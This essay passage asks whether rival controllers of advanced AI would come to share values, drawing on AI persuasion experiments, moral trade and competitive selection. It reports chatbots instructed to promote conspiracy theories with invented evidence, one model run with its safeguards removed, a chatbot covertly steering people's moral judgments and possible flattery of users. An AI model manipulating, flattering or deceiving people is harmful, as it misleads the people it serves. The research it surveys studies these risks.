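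MacAskill and Moorhouse advise people who give up on convergence not to respond by seizing power themselves. By their estimate, a person with a billionth of the world's power who increased it a hundredfold would raise the value of the future, as that person judges it, by about one part in a million. They think the same person could do more good, if minds do converge, by helping humanity to survive and reflect. They concede in a footnote that this argument works only for people who are not already extremely powerful, so it is least likely to apply to the developers closest to building advanced AI.

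## What do experiments and surveys show about reflection and moral agreement?

Nobody can run an experiment in which rival controllers of AI think about ethics for a million years with superhuman advisers. The nearest evidence comes from studies of ordinary people who talk to a chatbot for ten minutes to an hour, usually about politics or conspiracy theories, and from surveys of professional philosophers. We can use this evidence to test parts of the argument for convergence, such as whether AI can correct people's mistakes, but we can learn much less from it about where longer reflection would lead.

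### An AI mediator

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes a system built at Google DeepMind to help small groups agree. It is called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree. British adults in groups of about five each wrote a private opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted many statements on the group's behalf. A second predicted how each member would rank the drafts, and the system used those rankings in a simulated election to choose one. The members then criticised the winning statement, and the system revised it.

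The experiments involved 5,734 people. In one, a participant in each group acted as a mediator competing with the machine, with some training and the promise of a bonus. The groups preferred the machine's statement to the human mediator's 56% of the time.

The more important result is that people's own positions moved closer together. The researchers measured agreement as the percentage of a group on one side of an issue minus the percentage on the other. Agreement rose by about eight points on average. In a group of five, one person changing sides moves this measure by 40 points, so the rise is roughly equal to one person switching in one of every five groups. In a separate set of 75 groups, people read and rated each other's opinions without a mediator, and agreement did not change.

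The researchers then ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the British population. Every group discussed the same nine questions, and on five of them the groups tended to move in the same direction. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making asylum easier to obtain rose from 39% to 51%. Opinions on Brexit did not move. This result favours the convergence argument most, because groups that reflected separately ended up closer to one another. The researchers found no sign that slanted statements from the machine mediator had caused the shifts. But the analysis was exploratory, everyone lived in the same country, and every group used the same mediator.

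The machine also does not check facts, so if a group is misinformed, its statement may be too. The designers trained it to write statements that people would endorse, so when it works, it produces agreement whether or not the group is right. Someone might also endorse a statement as a fair summary of a disagreement they still have.

No independent team appears to have repeated the experiment, and much of the later criticism concerns its aims. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes two such objections. Volpe argues that Habermas did not think deliberation should aim at consensus, so a machine that optimises for consensus may conflict with the theory that inspired it. Palomo Hernández argues that the choices of training data, target and method of combining opinions each build in a view of what deliberation is for.

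The second objection matters for who builds AI. Yudkowsky hoped that a procedure consulting everybody would give much the same answer whoever ran it, but somebody has to decide how to combine what people want. According to *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, the developers of a predecessor to the Habermas Machine tried several rules, from weighing everyone's preferences equally to considering only the most dissatisfied person. Two controllers who both consulted all of humanity could therefore get different answers if they chose different rules.

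### Correcting mistakes of fact

In 2024, the psychologists Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published experiments in which people described a conspiracy theory they believed, then discussed it with a chatbot that argued against it. Belief in the theory fell by 0.79 standard deviations in one experiment and 1.15 in the other, which is a lot for a single conversation.

To find out why it worked, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, ran two more experiments with 2,193 American adults. They changed one feature of the conversation at a time. In the standard version of the first experiment, average confidence in the theory fell from 80.5 to 69.6 on a scale from 0 to 100. Telling people that the AI would try to change their minds made no detectable difference, and neither did presenting the conversation as a debate or halving the length of the AI's replies.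 When the researchers told the AI to persuade without using evidence or reasoning, confidence fell by only 3.8 points. (The experiment could reliably detect only differences of about six or seven points, so some of the other changes may have had smaller effects.)

In the second experiment, a control group talked to the AI about something unrelated, such as whether cats or dogs make better companions. Their confidence in the conspiracy theory fell by 1.4 points, compared with 14.6 for those who discussed it. A single tailored message had about 79% of the effect of a full conversation.

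These results suggest that people change their minds in response to evidence, even about beliefs that matter to them. But most participants moved only part of the way. Among those who began above the midpoint of the scale, 16.5% in the first experiment and 23.1% in the second ended below it. Conspiracy theories are an unusually favourable test, because whether the government staged an attack is a factual question. If two people disagree about how much suffering a work of art is worth, there may be no fact an AI could supply to settle it.

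### How persuasion produces agreement without accuracy

The same kind of conversation can also make people's beliefs less accurate. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) recruited 3,996 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory and told a chatbot to argue either for or against it. In their first experiment, which used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards, arguing against the theory lowered belief by 12.1 points and arguing for it raised belief by 13.6. The difference in size between the two effects was not statistically significant. An automated fact-check classed 91% of the theories as false, yet participants rated the chatbot that promoted them as more informative than the one that debunked them.

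Truth did have some advantages. Arguing against a theory changed belief by 40 points or more in 16% of people, compared with 7% for arguing in favor. A second conversation correcting the chatbot's false claims more than reversed their effect. In another experiment, when the researchers told the chatbot to use only accurate arguments, it raised belief in the theories by just 4.6 points, while its arguments against them worked about as well as before. It could still mislead people a little by choosing true facts that suggested a false conclusion.

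AI also persuades better than people who do it for a living. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) covers 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first experiment, British adults rated a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had weeks of notice, paid research time and the chance of a £1,000 prize. The debaters moved people 8.3 points more than a chat about an unrelated topic did, and AI moved them 4.6 points further. 43 of the debaters returned after about eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them, and they still moved people 4.1 points less than AI did.

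The AI's lead disappeared when the researchers limited it to the debaters' message length and writing speed. Its advantage seems to have come from how much it wrote. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without the limit and about 12 with it. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, and the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. People who heard more false claims were hardly more likely to think their partner had lied to them (correlation 0.05).

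A simple model shows why agreement is weak evidence of accuracy. Let x be a person's opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, and suppose that each conversation with an adviser moves it a fraction m of the way towards some target T:

x(n+1) = x(n) + m × (T − x(n))

If two people consult the same adviser, T cancels when we subtract one opinion from the other. The gap between them after n conversations is

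gap(n) = (1 − m)^n × gap(0)

Suppose the libertarian developer starts at 20 on a moral question, the religious developer starts at 80, and m is 10%. After 20 conversations, the gap has shrunk from 60 points to about 7. It shrinks by the same amount whether T is the moral truth, a popular mistake or the preference of the company that trained the adviser. If the developers consult different advisers, with targets T₁ and T₂, the gap instead approaches the distance between T₁ and T₂. Agreement is therefore evidence that people have heard similar advice, but we need some other reason to think the advice was good.

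The model leaves out forgetting, which is considerable. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Because a single conversation has little lasting effect, lasting agreement would probably require people to keep consulting the same adviser. A controller whose AI is always available might well bring that about.

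### Moral advice

Few experiments concern moral judgements specifically. One, *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), found that ChatGPT's advice changed people's answers to the dilemma of whether to sacrifice one person to save five, even when the advice came without an argument. This is some evidence against the view that AI advisers would improve our values by giving us better reasons.

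*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in Hong Kong with 53 people, whose average age was 23. They rated how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a poorly performing relative, on a nine-point scale. They then discussed some of the scenarios with a chatbot secretly instructed to argue for leniency if they had rated the act above the midpoint and for strictness if they had rated it below. Lenient conversations lowered the average rating from 7.5 to 7.1, and it was 7.0 two weeks later. Strict conversations, which only 26 people had, raised it from 3.2 to 4.4, and it was 4.7 two weeks later. Participants found this chatbot no more convincing than one that had chatted about other things, which the researchers take as a sign that participants did not notice its influence.

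The sample is small, and extreme ratings tend to drift towards the middle when people repeat a test. The chatbot was pushing in the same direction, so drift could explain some of the effect. The researchers report that further analyses ruled this out, but the comparison scenarios had an average rating of 5.4, so drift from above and below could have cancelled out. They also describe the effect as growing over the two weeks, although the change between the second and third ratings was not statistically significant.

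If the result holds up, it fits the model above, with T near the middle of the scale. People who began with opposite views moved closer together because a researcher had written instructions to bring that about, and nothing in the scenarios made the middle rating correct.

### Do different developers' advisers lead people to different views?

Rival controllers of advanced AI may get their advice from different companies' systems. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, randomly assigned 4,088 Americans to talk to one of six models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI, Meta and DeepSeek. Three-quarters discussed policy proposals and the rest talked about travel. The models had no instructions to persuade. About 44% of those who discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views.

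The six models had similar effects. Their effects differed significantly on only one of the 12 topics, American emissions targets, and that difference was no longer significant after correcting for the number of tests. But only about 40 people discussed each topic with each model, so the experiment could easily have missed moderate differences.

The researchers also compared these changes in opinion with those in four deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens reads balanced briefing material, discusses the issues in small groups and questions experts who disagree. Proposals that gained support in the polls tended to gain support after the chatbot conversations too. Because the two methods are so different, this mildly supports the view that reflection makes people's opinions converge.

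The polls had narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans, but the chatbots left it about the same. Opinions overall became slightly more spread out, though not clearly more than among people who had talked about travel. The researchers suggest that chatbots may flatter their users' existing views more than a political opponent would, but they did not test this. If they are right, two controllers of advanced AI who each reflected privately with an agreeable adviser could end up disagreeing as much as when they started.

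Other evidence suggests that developers' systems do differ on political questions or when given instructions. According to *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026), OpenAI's GPT readily took positions on contested issues and adapted them to the user's politics, while Google's Gemma declined to take any. xAI's Grok agreed with conservative users but gave liberal users centrist answers. These differences in what the systems tell people may not all affect what people believe.

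In the last of their conspiracy experiments, Costello and colleagues told models from four developers to promote a conspiracy theory and allowed them to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23.2 points, Grok 4 by 20.9 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16.1. GPT-5.2 mostly refused or argued against the theory, and belief fell by 14 points. Advisers that behave alike in casual conversation can therefore behave very differently when asked to mislead. Someone who controls an AI system could give it such instructions, and could also remove the safeguards that make it refuse, as the researchers did with GPT-4o in their first experiment.

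### People who have reflected for a long time

Philosophers spend their careers on questions that most people consider only occasionally, so their views offer some evidence of what years of reflection do without AI. In *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, Bourget and Chalmers collected the views of 1,785 English-speaking philosophers on 100 questions. On normative ethics, the theory of what makes actions right or wrong, no majority favoured consequentialism, which judges actions by their outcomes, deontology, which emphasises duties and rules, or virtue ethics, which starts from good character. More philosophers accepted moral realism than rejected it, but a substantial minority rejected it. Many of them therefore agree that there is a moral truth but disagree about what it is.

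An optimist can reply that philosophers have the same limited brains as everyone else, which is why Bostrom expects AI to do better. The survey can't settle whether he is right. It also doesn't show whether philosophers agree more than they would have without their training, or whether people who disagree about theory would make different choices if they ran the world. But the result should discourage anyone who expects a few years of honest thought to produce agreement.

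### Which steps of the argument does this support?

The argument for convergence starts from the claim that much moral disagreement comes from factual mistakes or bad reasoning. None of these experiments tested that claim directly by correcting people's factual beliefs and then measuring whether their moral views moved closer together. The deliberative polls give it some support because they narrowed partisan differences, but the chatbot conversations didn't narrow them, which is slight evidence against it.

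The second step, that advanced AI would correct such mistakes, has the best support. Today's systems already correct false beliefs in conspiracy theories, and more capable ones should do it better. But this depends on whoever controls the AI wanting it to be accurate. They can have it produce flattery or propaganda instead, and the people who receive it may not notice.

Experiments and surveys have barely tested the third step, that people's values would be nearly the same once the mistakes were gone. The citizens' assembly result is weak evidence for it and the result on philosophers is weak evidence against it, but we could see both whether or not values eventually converge.

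Experiments show that conversation can change behaviour as well as opinion, at least briefly, which bears on whether controllers would act on their idealised values. Hackenburg and colleagues gave people a £1 bonus and the chance to donate some of it to Save the Children. People who had talked to an AI gave 14.7 pence more on average than those who had talked to professional fundraisers. About four and a half months later, neither group's conversation had a detectable effect on a new donation. People can also change their beliefs without changing their behaviour much. In Costello and colleagues' last experiment, people whom a chatbot had persuaded of a conspiracy theory were not much more willing to post in support of it.

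Some people may not want to reflect with an AI. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a survey of 1,850 Germans, who were less willing to take part in deliberation if AI helped to run it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. They had not seen what the AI could do, so experience might change their minds. A controller would have much more to lose than these respondents, because following his AI adviser's conclusions could mean abandoning the plans he sought power for.

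## Could bargaining between groups make agreement on values unnecessary?

The libertarian and religious developers might never share each other's values, but they could still strike a deal that gives each of them most of what they want. In their Forethought essay, MacAskill and Moorhouse call such bargaining the most likely way to reach a mostly-great future, if only a narrow range of futures would be that good. It requires much less than WAM-convergence, because only some of the people with power need to reach the correct moral view and act on it, perhaps as few as one in a million, or about 8,000 people today. Those people would have to get the rest of what they want by trading with everyone else.

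### Moral trade

In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) defines moral trade as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. In his main example, Victoria is a vegetarian who worries about farm animals. Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight global poverty and thinks animals don't matter morally. Paul agrees to give up meat if Victoria gives 1% of her income to fight poverty. Both think the deal makes the world better, even though neither has persuaded the other.

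Trade can work even between people on opposite sides of an issue. Rebecca is about to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun rights, and Christopher is about to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun control. Since the two gifts would roughly cancel out, they agree to send both to Oxfam, which they both like. They don't have to agree on how effective the campaigns are. If each thinks their own side's campaigners are twice as effective as the other's, each sees the two gifts together as worth the same as $500 to their own side. They should then take the deal if they think a dollar to Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar to their own side.

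People rarely make such trades today, and Ord thinks the main obstacle is trust. Victoria needs to know that Paul is keeping to his diet, which she could check. She also needs to know that he wouldn't have given up meat anyway, and even Paul may not be sure of that.

### Dividing up the galaxies

MacAskill and Moorhouse apply the idea on a much larger scale. Suppose most people want a good society of a familiar kind and are satisfied once they have enough of it. A smaller group are total utilitarians, who think that twice as many happy lives are twice as good. The first group could take the Milky Way and the second could take every other galaxy within reach, and both would get nearly all they want.

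A simple example shows why the starting balance of power might not matter much. Suppose there are a million reachable galaxies besides our own, and each group starts with a share of every galaxy equal to its share of power. The first group cares only about how much of the Milky Way it gets. The table gives the percentage of the best possible outcome that each group achieves, by its own standards.

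| First group's share of power | First group, no trade | First group, with trade | Utilitarians, no trade | Utilitarians, with trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 99% | 99% | 100% | 1% | 99.9999% |
| 50% | 50% | 100% | 50% | 99.9999% |
| 1% | 1% | 100% | 99% | 99.9999% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

If the utilitarians start with 1% of the power, they can trade their 1% of the Milky Way for 990,000 galaxies that the majority has no use for. The outcome is almost the same for any split of power between 1% and 99%. But a group that starts with no power has nothing to trade, so it gets no galaxies.

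Real bargaining would be more complicated. A majority with even a slight interest in distant galaxies would ask for more in return for giving them up, and the terms would depend on what each side could expect if the talks failed.

### What makes such bargains possible

The groups in this example can trade because they want different places. MacAskill and Moorhouse list other differences that would also allow trade. One group may want rocky planets to live on while another wants to preserve beautiful regions of space. Some people may want resources soon, to benefit those alive now, while others don't mind waiting. People also differ in their attitudes to risk. Even a very advanced civilisation may be unable to tell whether aliens have already settled a distant galaxy, so a cautious group could let a bolder one take the chance on that galaxy in exchange for something closer to home.

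Sometimes one use of resources can satisfy two views. If one group cares only about bliss and another mainly about wisdom, they could create a society of people who are both very blissful and very wise. Each group might then get more of what it values than if they had divided the resources. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this kind of outcome a "hybrid good".

Advanced AI might also remove some of the obstacles Ord describes. It could make contracts that nobody can break, and billions of AI delegates could search for deals that no human negotiator would have time to find. MacAskill and Moorhouse mostly imagine this bargaining happening before people settle space widely, so the parties would be trading claims to places nobody had reached yet.

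### When both sides want everything

Trade works much less well when both groups value resources in direct proportion to the amount. Suppose the other group also thought that twice as many galaxies were twice as good, but wanted to fill them with something the utilitarians considered worthless. Neither side would own anything that the other valued more, so they would have little to gain from trading. If each started with half the galaxies, each would end up with about half of what it wanted.

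Only a hybrid good could improve on this. If a compromise use of a galaxy were 60% as good as the ideal use by each side's standards, using every galaxy that way would raise each side from 50% to 60%. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) points out that even a perfect compromise could only double what each side gets. For a hundredfold gain, a hundred groups would need to find a use that was nearly ideal by all their standards. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that even two such groups would gain much, since the most efficient way to produce what each wants is probably very specific.

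Similar values can make trade harder. In one example, Annie and Bob both care about worship but pray to different gods, while Claudia cares about the environment. Annie has more to gain from a deal with Claudia than with Bob, because nobody can devote the same act of worship to two rival gods.

Starting shares of power still matter for views that always favor having more resources. People who want ever more resources for moral reasons are unusual today, and people who want them for other reasons may be too. MacAskill and Moorhouse guess that if altruists are one in 1,000 people overall, they might be about one in 100 of those who always want more. But great wealth and long reflection may lead many more people to want ever more resources, some for selfish reasons. Trade could also give these people control of most resources, since cautious people would sell them the distant and risky ones.

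### Threats

Someone who can bargain can also threaten. Suppose Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice could threaten to mistreat many animals unless Bob gives her resources for something he thinks worthless. Whether he gives in or refuses, Bob would probably prefer a world in which Alice had never existed.

Most of the damage comes from threats that people carry out. Let s be the share of all resources spent on carrying them out, and let w be how heavily the resulting harms weigh against the best goods that the same resources could produce. If everything else goes to the best possible use, the value of the future as a fraction of the best is

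V = (1 − s) − w × s

A future that spends 1% of its resources on threats and 99% on flourishing is worth 98% as much as the best future if harms and goods weigh equally. If harms weigh a hundred times as much, its total value is slightly negative, so it is worse than an empty universe.

MacAskill and Moorhouse think many moral views are vulnerable to this. Some people hold that suffering matters more than happiness. It may also take fewer resources to produce something terrible than something equally good. On other views, there is a limit to how good the future can be but not to how bad, and extra goods don't make up for the bads. Views that limit goodness are much less vulnerable if they allow goods to make up for bads and don't weigh the bads too heavily.

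A threat can also do harm even if no one carries it out. People with good values may be less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources to people without such scruples. The law forbids blackmail and threats of violence, but no legal system rules out every threat to destroy something of value, and it isn't obvious that every group would agree to one that did.

Ord discusses a milder version of the problem, in which someone starts eating meat in the hope that a vegetarian will pay him to stop. He isn't very worried, because people who thought their offers were making things worse would stop making them. This reasoning is less reassuring for threats, because the victim hasn't made an offer and so can't withdraw one. Nobody knows how common serious threats would be. There is little public writing on them, partly because discussing them may make them more likely, and MacAskill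 and Moorhouse say they have not looked into the question in depth.

### Things that everyone values a little

Another kind of bargain can work even between people who want ever more resources. Forethought's paper on moral public goods describes a million people who each own a galaxy. Each would most like to fill it with simulated copies of themselves, and would value a galaxy of flourishing strangers only a thousandth as much. Without an agreement, they all choose copies. But if they all agree to create flourishing strangers instead, each person values all million galaxies, which together are worth a thousand times as much to them as one galaxy of copies.

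An agreement to pursue a shared good is worthwhile if the number of people who join, multiplied by how much each values that good relative to their own project, is more than one. If each person values it a thousandth as much as their own project, the agreement is worthwhile for a million people but not for 500. A sole ruler with the same preferences would choose copies of themselves over the shared good, so the result depends on how many people share power, even if they are all equally selfish.

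Each person would do even better if everyone else helped the strangers while they kept their own galaxy for copies of themselves. A contract that takes effect only if everybody signs will fail if one person refuses. If it needs only 90% of them, each person can hope to be among the other 10%. People might even alter their own minds to stop caring about the strangers, so that they could truthfully refuse to contribute. The paper therefore favours spreading power widely while keeping a government that can tax people for things they vote for. Without such a government, many independent owners might do worse than a dictator, because if people's selfish wants are limited, a dictator can satisfy their own and have plenty left over, whereas billions of owners have to satisfy all of theirs first.

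The paper also considers people who always spend a fixed fraction of their income on good causes, however much good the money does, as most people seem to today. Neither a wider spread of power nor better coordination would change how much they spend. People might also agree to fund something bad, such as punishing wrongdoers far too harshly.

### One ruler has nobody to trade with

Trade gives no reason to expect a good future from a dictator, because a ruler who already owns everything has no need to buy anything. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that the fewer people hold power, the less likely it is that any of them has the correct moral view. Suppose one person in a thousand would reach that view and act on it, and that people come to power regardless of their views. The chance that at least one of n rulers is such a person is

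1 − 0.999^n

If each ruler independently has a 0.1% chance of holding the correct moral view, the chance that at least one does is 0.1% for one ruler, 1% for ten and 63% for a thousand. If that view is easy to satisfy, one such ruler might be enough.

If both developers would leave power spread among many groups, it may matter little which of them wins, at least to people whose wants are easy to satisfy. If one would share power and the other would keep it, which of them wins could decide almost everything. A developer with unappealing values who leaves others some bargaining power may therefore be better than one with attractive values who doesn't. Whether an early lead in AI would allow anyone to keep all the power is a separate question.

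Spreading power isn't enough if the rules prevent people from using it. A majority could ban something that a minority values greatly, even if the majority cares little about it, much as most rich countries ban psychedelic drugs. Timing matters too, because many people would settle for modest comforts if they bargained today but might hold out for galaxies once they had those comforts.

A speculative idea called evidential cooperation in large worlds would make concentrated power less worrying. The universe may contain enormous numbers of beings who make decisions in much the same way as a ruler on Earth. If the ruler chooses to create something that they all value, this is evidence that they will do the same, so he has a selfish reason to choose it even though he can never communicate with them. The argument depends on a disputed theory of rational choice, and on the ruler accepting that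 theory.

### Making a deal before anyone wins

Rivals could also agree to share power before they know who will win. In Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), Moorhouse imagines that the United States and China each have an even chance of winning 10,000 units of resources or being left with 1. They could instead agree to take 5,000 each. If each values every tenfold increase equally, so that going from 10 units to 100 is as good as going from 100 to 1,000, the gamble is worth only as much as a guaranteed 100 units, and both should strongly prefer the deal.

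With these numbers, a gamble with probability p of winning is worth 10,000^p units. A country with a 90% chance of winning would value the gamble at about 4,000 units and accept an equal split of 5,000 units each. At 95%, it would value the gamble at about 6,300 and refuse. The rivals would therefore have to make the deal early, while neither was far ahead. They would also have to be cautious. A country that valued resources in direct proportion to their amount would turn the deal down even at equal odds, because it would value the gamble at 5,000.5 units.

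No higher authority can enforce an agreement between two great powers, and whichever pulled ahead would be tempted to break it. Moorhouse suggests they could grow in step while inspecting each other, or jointly build AI systems to enforce the terms. He is unsure this would work, but more hopeful than not. Early deals also commit people before they understand what they are giving up. In the 1990s, for example, the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth, and most people quickly sold theirs for very little.

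Commenters on *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (finm, 2026), Moorhouse's summary for the Effective Altruism Forum, raised further objections. Owen Cotton-Barratt suspected that wise deals would look quite different from any Moorhouse describes, and suggested agreeing only on general principles and leaving wiser people to apply them later. Michael Dickens thought that countries able to cooperate closely enough to make such deals should agree not to build superintelligent AI until there is broad agreement on how to do so safely.

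The commenter OscarD argued that two lasting powers might fight, threaten each other or waste resources racing to settle space. He would prefer them to build a single AI together and give each side some influence over its decisions, because he expects trading off values to be easier within one system than between two. This would remove the rival armies but require both sides to trust one system with everything. If the design favoured one side, the other would have nothing left to bargain with.

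## Would competition override what the first controller wanted?

Some people expect competition to slowly replace the first controller's values with whatever values help a group grow, without anyone intending it. If they are right, it doesn't matter much in the long run who builds advanced AI, because the differences between developers will disappear even if nobody reflects or compromises. Rivals would also have less reason to make deals, since a deal is worth making only if both sides will still want what they bargained for when they get it.

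Suppose the religious developer wins, and his faith requires a weekly day of rest, when every factory and data centre he controls shuts down. A small community that doesn't share his faith runs its machines all seven days. If growth is proportional to hours worked and the community grows by 2% a year, his economy grows by only about 1.7%. The community's share of the world economy therefore rises every year, even though it never attacks him or tries to convert his followers. In the end his followers either give up the day of rest or become a small minority.

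This is natural selection applied to values. Groups differ in ways that affect how fast they grow, they pass those differences on to their successors, and nothing stops the faster ones from taking a growing share.

### How long would it take?

Let a group hold a share s of the world's resources, and let it grow faster than everyone else by g a year. The ratio of its resources to everyone else's starts at s ÷ (1 − s) and rises exponentially at the rate g. The group draws level with the rest of the world after

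T = ln((1 − s) ÷ s) ÷ g

years. A group with 1% of the resources that grows 0.1% a year faster needs ln(99) ÷ 0.001 years, or about 4,600. After another 4,600 years it has 99%. The community in the example grows almost 0.3 percentage points faster than the religious regime, so if it starts with 1%, it draws level in about 1,600 years.

| Faster group's starting share | Years to draw level, growing 1% a year faster | Growing 0.1% faster | Growing 0.001% faster |
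|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 220 | 2,200 | 220,000 |
| 1% | 460 | 4,600 | 460,000 |
| One in a million | 1,400 | 14,000 | 1.4 million |
| One in a billion | 2,100 | 21,000 | 2.1 million |

The starting share has little effect on how long a faster-growing rival takes to overtake, because the time depends on the logarithm of that share. A developer who took all but a millionth of the world's resources would still lose their majority within 14,000 years to a rival growing 0.1% a year faster. That is a long time for human institutions, but about 1.4% of a million years.

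These figures assume that the faster group keeps its edge for thousands of years, which is a strong assumption. An economy growing at 2% a year would be more than 10^39 times larger after 4,600 years, so growth will almost certainly slow to near zero long before then. Once every resource has an owner, a faster group can increase its share only if others sell, waste or lose what they have. The slower group would also have centuries to notice the trend and change its habits.

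### Racing through space

Selection could easily operate among space settlers, because settlers travelling near the speed of light would be very hard to govern from home. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) tried to predict their behaviour without knowing what they originally wanted.

In his model, colonists send out "seeds", which land at an "oasis" such as a star, grow a colony there and launch more seeds. Let N be the number of seeds a colony launches, and let A be the number that must set out for one to survive the journey. At the leading edge of settlement nearly every oasis is empty, so on average each colony founds

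G = N ÷ A

new colonies. Suppose G is greater than 1. Some colonists could then launch their seeds earlier or send them farther, losing some growth by doing so, and still replace themselves. They would pull ahead, and their descendants would form the new leading edge. This continues until G falls to 1 and nobody can go any faster without dying out.

On average, one of the seeds a colony launches survives to found another colony. Settlers who kept some resources for art, worship or a comfortable life have fallen behind, so the colonists at the leading edge are those who put everything into getting ahead, no matter who first sent them out.

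Hanson states that the result requires values to vary or mutate, colonies to be free to act on them, and settlement to continue long enough for selection to take effect. He also assumes that nobody can enforce a claim to an empty oasis, so the first seed to land gets it. In a later essay on the space frontier, Hanson (2008) wrote that the mix of personalities among our descendants would depend on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era.

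Even if the model is right about the leading edge, most of the settled universe would eventually lie far behind it. Hanson expects few colonists to stay in these regions, and the model allows large quiet areas with vast unused resources. He also assumes that all colonists have the same preferences, which leaves out anyone who would be happy to live on what the leaders left. A slower group might therefore still have plenty of resources after losing the race.

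Selection also needs many generations. Covering a billion light years takes a hundred million generations in hops of ten light years, but only one if a probe can fly the whole way. *Space races*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, contrasts Hanson's short hops with a model of long-range settlement that has few generations, which would give selection far fewer chances to act. But that model does not optimise for speed, and the paper allows that competition among the settlers might lead them to different strategies.

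### What competitors give up

The same pressure could act on Earth. Alexander (2014), in *Meditations on Moloch*, describes a general pattern in which people competing for one thing can get more of it by sacrificing something else they value. Those who make the sacrifice outcompete those who refuse. Once all the remaining competitors have made the sacrifice, none of them has an advantage any more, and they have all lost what they gave up. The process can then repeat with something else.

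*The future of human evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) considers a possible outcome of this competition, in which evolution keeps producing complex and intelligent forms of organisation but gradually eliminates every kind of being we care about. There might then be a great deal of technological progress but nobody to benefit from it.

Human workers would probably be among the first things that competitors gave up. Once AI does every job better and more cheaply, a company or army that keeps people in important positions for their own sake is at a disadvantage. A controller who insists on approving every decision is slower than a rival who leaves decisions to AI. The worry that people could lose power this way, without any AI system rebelling, is often called "gradual disempowerment". Governments and companies have treated ordinary people tolerably well partly because they needed them as workers,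 taxpayers and soldiers, and advanced AI could remove that need.

People can decide what work is for even if they are useless as workers. Parents who hire a guard to protect their child don't have to be good at guarding. Similarly, AI systems could do all the work while pursuing goals that people had chosen, for the benefit of people who contributed nothing. So the loss of human jobs doesn't by itself erase the first controller's values. For competition to override those values, he must lose control of his AI systems, or the values must put him at a competitive disadvantage.

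A similar gap exists in the argument that nobody chooses which technologies to adopt, because anyone who refuses a useful one falls behind. Competition may force automation largely regardless of what the first controller thinks of it, but rivals can use the same tools for different ends. The United States and the Soviet Union both built steelworks, rockets and nuclear weapons, and they remained very different societies.

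### Races that everyone would rather stop

In some races, every competitor would be better off if they all slowed down. Suppose two states each spend 20% of their output on weapons. If both cut their spending to 5%, neither would be more vulnerable to the other, and each would have 15% of its output free for other things. Each keeps spending because it can't trust the other to cut back. A race to settle space would be similar if all the settlers wanted to enjoy the stars they reached but burned up most of them for fear of arriving second.

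The remedy is coordination. This may be difficult, but nobody in the race prefers the wasteful outcome, so everyone has a reason to seek a treaty they can verify and enforce. If AI makes agreements as easy to enforce as optimists about bargaining hope, these races might waste a lot of resources for a while without deciding whose values survive.

Coordination helps much less against a rival who likes the race. Some groups, often called "locusts" by writers on the subject, would want only to expand as fast as possible and would use each star only as fuel for reaching the next. The religious developer could offer to slow down if the locusts did, but they don't want to slow down. He also couldn't easily make a trade like the one that gave the utilitarians distant galaxies in the earlier example, because anything he gave the locusts would help them expand. If such a group also has an advantage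 in the race, that advantage comes from its values, and a treaty that suits both sides may not exist.

### Copying a rival's strategy

The main reply to the selection argument is that good values needn't be a disadvantage, because anyone can do what the most ruthless competitor does and use what they gain for different ends later. AI safety researchers call this the strategy-stealing assumption. The name comes from game theory, where mathematicians can prove for some games that the second player has no winning strategy, because the first player could have used it instead.

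Suppose a utilitarian competes with an AI that wants to make paperclips. Both need energy, factories, weapons and reliable successors, and the utilitarian can gather them in exactly the same way as the paperclip-maker. The utilitarian can wait until the contest is over to start making happy people, just as the AI can wait to start making paperclips. Selection can't favour either of them, since they behave identically until then.

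The assumption is most convincing in space. A self-copying probe would have to carry maps, designs for machinery and an AI able to run the whole operation. An instruction to create good lives once the probes have nowhere left to go would add very little to that information, and an instruction to obey orders sent later could be even shorter.

We can work out how much a small delay would matter. If a group sets out h years before its rival but travels slower by a fraction ε of the rival's speed, the rival catches up after

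h ÷ ε

years. With a one-year head start and a 1% handicap, the rival catches up in a century. With a handicap of one part in a trillion, catching up takes a trillion years. Over a journey of 10 billion light years, the slower group would arrive a hundredth of a light year behind, which is less than the effect of a few unlucky collisions.

Even this tiny handicap would eventually matter if space went on forever. But the universe is expanding, and distant galaxies are receding so fast that only those within some billions of light years are reachable, which limits the distance over which selection can act. There may also be little variation to select from, because computers can copy instructions far more reliably than living things copy their genes, by comparing copies and correcting errors.

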